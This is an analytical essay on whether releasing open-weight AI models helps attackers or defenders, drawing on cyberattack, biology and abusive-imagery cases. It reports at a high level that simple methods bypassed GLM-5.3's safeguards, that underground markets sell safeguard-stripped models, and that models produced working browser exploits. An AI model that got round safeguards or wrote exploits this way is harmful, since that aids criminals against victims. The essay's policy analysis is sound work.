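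Defenders gain from a warning if they did not already know about the danger, a remedy exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Often at least one of these conditions is not met. In the 1960s, research on centrifuges for enriching uranium would have helped a country build a bomb, but it would not have helped anyone defend against one. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against.

Computer security is an unusually favourable case for publication. Software flaws are often easy to repair, and they are easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so an attacker may well find one without help. Shevlane and Dafoe gave three reasons why AI would usually be a less favourable case.

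- AI imitates people, so its misuse tends to exploit social habits that nobody can quickly change. In one case criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The weakness was that people recognise each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.
- Detecting AI is a limited defence. Attackers can train a system to avoid the detector, and checking for fake voices might mean monitoring everyone's calls and flagging many innocent ones.
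- The defenders are often large technology companies with their own AI researchers. They are more likely than most attackers to make the same discovery themselves, so they need the publication less.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered benefits to security but not others, such as economic growth and better science. Someone could therefore agree that publishing a particular model would make misuse worse and still think its developer should publish it.

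### From GPT-2's text to GLM-5.3's hacking

The release of GPT-2 mainly helped a small group of people who could run the model but had neither the skill nor the computers to copy it. A government that wanted to automate its propaganda could have trained a similar model itself, as two master's students did with donated computing power.

The defences were also poor. Some researchers proposed warning the public that more of what they read might be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that this would burden readers and might make them distrust true information. OpenAI's detector was not accurate enough to filter a social network on its own.

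Publishing GPT-2 offered attackers a little help and defenders not much more. The framework gives the likely direction of the effect but not its size, and GPT-2 was too weak for the effect to be large in either direction.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August 2026, is nearly the opposite case. Hardly any criminals could afford to train such a model, but many can afford to run it, so many more people gain from the release. Programmers can also repair the software flaws that the model finds.

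Getting those fixes installed is the difficult part. Company staff often have to test a fix first in case it crashes their systems, and many fixes require shutting something down for a while. Most cyberattacks target known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

Another difference from ordinary disclosure is that a model that is good at hacking can keep finding flaws, even in software written after its release, whereas a researcher who reveals one flaw gives defenders one thing to fix. Defenders can benefit from this too, but only if they keep running such a model on their own systems and act on the results.

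Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They thought attackers often have an advantage, because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything, but described the overall balance as unclear and contentious. That variation between fields is a good reason to look at each type of harm separately.

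### Marginal risk compared with what?

Hardly anyone objects to judging a release by its marginal risk. People disagree about what to assume an attacker would use instead of the published model.

Comparing a model with **web search** gives the largest figure, because it includes everything that AI adds to what a person could find and do without it. This is a sensible way to estimate how dangerous AI has become, but it overstates what each new model adds, because it includes abilities that people already had from older models.

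Compared with closed models, GLM-5.3 added no new capability. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox security patches. But an attacker would have needed access to that model, which Anthropic restricted.

Closed models sold to the public come with safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, and that the same methods failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they were comparing a rival's product with their own. Even so, developers do have less control over open-weight models, because anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards altogether.

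However, some criminals buy access to closed models from illegal resellers. For them, the advantages of open weights are a lower price and access that no provider can cut off, which may matter a lot to someone running thousands of attacks.

Comparing a model with earlier open-weight models usually gives the smallest figure, which falls as other developers publish theirs. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June 2026. CAISI found that Kimi K3, released in July, was better, and by September CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first.

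Small gains for attackers can still compound into a large one. If each of ten successive models makes attackers 8 percent more effective than the previous one did, they end up more than twice as effective (1.08^10 ≈ 2.16), even though no single release looks important.

Shevlane and Dafoe held that researchers could not justify publishing a paper by saying that it adds only a little to existing work or that someone else would publish anyway.

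That goes a bit too far for a developer that wants to know what its own release will cause. People already have the earlier open-weight models, and withholding the new one will not take those away. But those models are a poor baseline for judging whether companies should publish weights in general, because they are a result of that practice. It makes more sense there to compare a world with strong open-weight models to one where people could use strong models only through their developers.

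### Cyberattacks

The most direct test of GLM-5.3's value to an attacker is Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026). Fixes for flaws in open-source software are often public before users receive them, and they can reveal what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this delay.

The attacks worked against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening a malicious web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours, while Firefox issues updates every week.

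The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research in total, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal would have to pay for some of that too, but it is mostly a one-off cost, and a gang could spread it over many victims or sell the result.

The model also failed against Google Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on that target. They cautioned that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They did not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall, and their result doesn't settle the question. But it shows that an ability Anthropic had demonstrated with a restricted model in the spring was available in a downloadable model by the autumn.

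#### What the NCSC saw

A few weeks later, on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in real attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC found that attackers had combined software meant for testing an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models.

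Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. One of these tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The tools were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working by hand, and they learned from their failures immediately.

The NCSC also gave reasons not to exaggerate the threat. None of the weaknesses was new, and the AI systems used tools that a typical attacker already had. The systems' activity was easy to detect, though the agency thought future tools might be harder to spot. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

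That last finding is less comforting than it sounds, because many organisations have never followed good practice. They got away with it partly because nobody had time to look for their mistakes. A forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. If AI makes it easy to search every small company for old mistakes, harm can increase a lot without any new kind of attack.

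Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's annual review had seemed more reassuring. Software makers were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever, and the Linux kernel project had repaired more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements could be right if attackers were using AI mostly on old flaws and had not yet made much use of the many newly discovered ones.

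The agency expected this to get worse. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, thought AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet reliable enough.

This is decent evidence that open-weight models have contributed to real harm, because the NCSC handles incidents itself and had no product to promote. But it did not say how many of the attackers used open-weight models and how many used stolen or resold access to closed ones.

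### Biology

The fear in biology is that a model will help someone who lacks the usual training make a dangerous pathogen. The outlook is bleak under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, because defenders who learn of the danger may be able to do little about it. Vaccines take time to develop and distribute, and some viruses have none.

The framework also gives a reason not to overstate the threat, because published knowledge varies in how much else a person needs before they can use it. Advice from a model does not supply a laboratory, materials or practical experience. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous orders whichever model the customer consulted, so some controls still work after the weights are public.

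Direct evidence about open-weight models comes mostly from tests of knowledge and reasoning, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss in 2025. By then, OpenAI was treating one of its closed products as a higher risk in biology.

Open-weight models have usually caught up with closed ones within several months, so by the end of 2026 some had probably reached a similar level. The delay may be different in biology, though, and a model that scores well on a test can't necessarily help someone make a weapon.

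Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that although doctors know how to poison people and many virus researchers know how to make a bioweapon, they rarely do, because the long training that gives them these skills also teaches them a moral code. AI can provide some of the ability without the training. The article also argues that safeguards on the large companies' models will not prevent this in the long run, because small, cheap open models will be able to give the same advice.

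Training probably has this effect, but it can't be the only reason such crimes are rare. Few people of any profession want to cause mass death, and those who do may lack patience or money. Open-weight models could remove one obstacle without making an attack likely. But one successful attack could do enormous harm, so even a small increase in the probability of one would matter.

Nobody has publicly linked a biological attack to an open-weight model. For now, concern about such attacks rests on tests and on reasoning about what people might do. The evidence of actual harm is much weaker than it is for hacking.

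### Abusive imagery

People already use image generators to make sexual images of children, and of adults who never agreed to appear in them. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child abuse, reported that offenders were making sexual images of children with freely available generators. They could run the software on their own computers, where no company would notice.

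This harm fits the framework's warnings better than hacking does, because no patch can fix it and nobody can reliably remove every copy of an image once it has spread. Software can help websites find known images, but an offender who can make new ones at home creates more work for the people trying to find them.

Open weights probably increase the harm compared with a well-run closed service, which can block requests and report the people who make them. Even without open weights, offenders could edit photographs by hand or might find closed services with poor safeguards. But editing by hand takes skill and several hours, whereas a person with an image generator can produce many images quickly. Part of that difference comes from image generators in general, and part from their availability without supervision.

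This harm is easy to overlook when debate focuses on catastrophes. It is serious but happens to one victim at a time, so the total might be very large without any single event that everyone remembers.

### Research, defence, privacy and competition

#### Research and defence

Researchers who study AI's dangers also use open weights. Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, and AISI says this includes part of its own transparency team's work. This benefit is fairly secure, because a researcher who already has a copy does not need the developer's permission to publish an unwelcome result.

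Epoch AI's study of Firefox is an example of defensive work with an open-weight model. The researchers told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that their attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in October. According to Axios, Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The figures are the company's own, but they suggest that open-weight models help defenders in practice.

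The largest documented gains for defenders came from a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, and did not depend on published weights. Fasano and colleagues reported that organisations with early access to the model had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* described a dramatic change in a few months, due to better models and better ways of using them.

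Open weights are more useful to defenders that no AI company has chosen as a partner. A small software project can start work without applying for access, and a bank can examine confidential code without sending it to an outside service.

It isn't clear that these defenders are numerous or active enough to offset the help attackers get. In an assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC thought capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for both attackers and defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observed that the model had given credibility to both sides of the argument about releasing weights.

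#### Privacy

Customers of a closed model have to trust its developer with every question and document they submit. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep medical records or legal files to itself.

This benefit depends on how people run the model. Kimi K3 is too large for most organisations' computers, and a company that pays another to host it has to trust that host. Smaller models are easier to keep private, and they improve quickly. Research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models able to run on home graphics cards matched frontier models within a year.

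Hospitals and criminals want the same privacy when they use a model. Any system that reported dangerous use to the developer would also reveal something about the patients or clients of honest users, so there may be no way to keep all of the benefit without some of the risk.

#### Competition

Open-weight models are often cheap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with comparable abilities as an agent. In AISI's hacking tests, on the tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50, almost 45 times as much.

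Not all of this saving is due to open weights, because Z.ai or DeepSeek could have charged the same low price for a closed model. But publishing the weights gives customers some protection, because other companies can also host the model and take business from a developer that raises its price.

Lower prices may also let a school or small business afford AI that it otherwise couldn't, a social benefit that a comparison of attackers and defenders leaves out. The same low prices help criminals, a concern raised in the articles that praised GLM-5.2's price. For most ordinary uses, though, cheaper AI can be worthwhile without improving security.

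### What cannot be blamed on open weights

Some of the harm that people attribute to open-weight models came from closed ones or from AI in general. The published evidence rarely separates these sources.

Descriptions of an attack can mislead readers about whether it involved open weights. In August, researchers found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, Axios reported. An agent is software that gives a model instructions and tools, and an open-source agent can work with a closed model, so this finding does not show that the attackers had downloaded any weights.

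Criminals can also buy AI tools from many suppliers. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described underground markets selling custom models, AI hacking services and models with defeated safeguards. If open-weight models disappeared, some buyers would switch to stolen access to closed models and others would give up because that was too expensive or risky, but nobody knows how many would do each.

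Counting reported cases of misuse does not settle whether open weights have caused the harm that was feared, because much of the detailed evidence comes from companies that can monitor their own customers. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic found signs that AI had allowed unskilled attackers to work at a much higher level. Those attackers were using Anthropic's closed models, so open weights cannot explain their success.

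But the firm also noted that Anthropic could see only the misuse of its own products, and that skilled attackers might choose open-weight models to avoid being watched. A list with many cases involving closed models and few involving open ones might therefore reflect who kept the records, and would not show that open weights were safer.

The defensive benefits are just as easy to misattribute. A repaired flaw might otherwise have gone unnoticed for another ten years, or an attacker might have found it the following week. Crediting open weights for every attack that such a repair prevented is the same mistake as blaming them for every attack that used AI.

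Investigators could improve this evidence by recording which model an attacker used whenever they can find out. They would also need to estimate what the attacker would have done without it, which will probably remain a matter of judgment.

### Why the absence of a catastrophe settles little

Open-weight models have been widely used for several years without a known catastrophe. This is evidence against the prediction that the early models would cause a disaster soon after their release, but it is much weaker evidence about the risks of the models of late 2026.

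The dangerous abilities are recent. According to Lawfare, an evaluation of a Kimi model released in January 2026 found that it did well on structured hacking tasks but was worse than the leading closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a little over three months by early December. Earlier years of safety with weaker models are little evidence of what people will do with GLM-5.3.

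Three months would be a short test even if the danger were very large. Suppose that models like GLM-5.3 caused one catastrophe a year on average, with the same chance every day. The probability of seeing none in the first three months would be

e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78.

Even if the risk were intolerable, there would be a 78 percent chance of three months passing without a catastrophe. For a rarer catastrophe, three months without one would be even weaker evidence of safety.

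Attackers also need time to learn how to use a new tool. In cryptography, Inman thought the NSA's fears had come true only in part, because few people wanted encryption at first. There is probably enough demand for cheap hacking, but criminals still have to build software around the models and find a way to make money. The NCSC's account suggests that some had done so by September.

A catastrophe may never happen. Organisations could repair their systems faster than attackers improve, and the physical difficulty of making a biological weapon could continue to deter even people who have good advice. If defenders succeed, later observers may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated, even though the warnings may have helped the defenders succeed.
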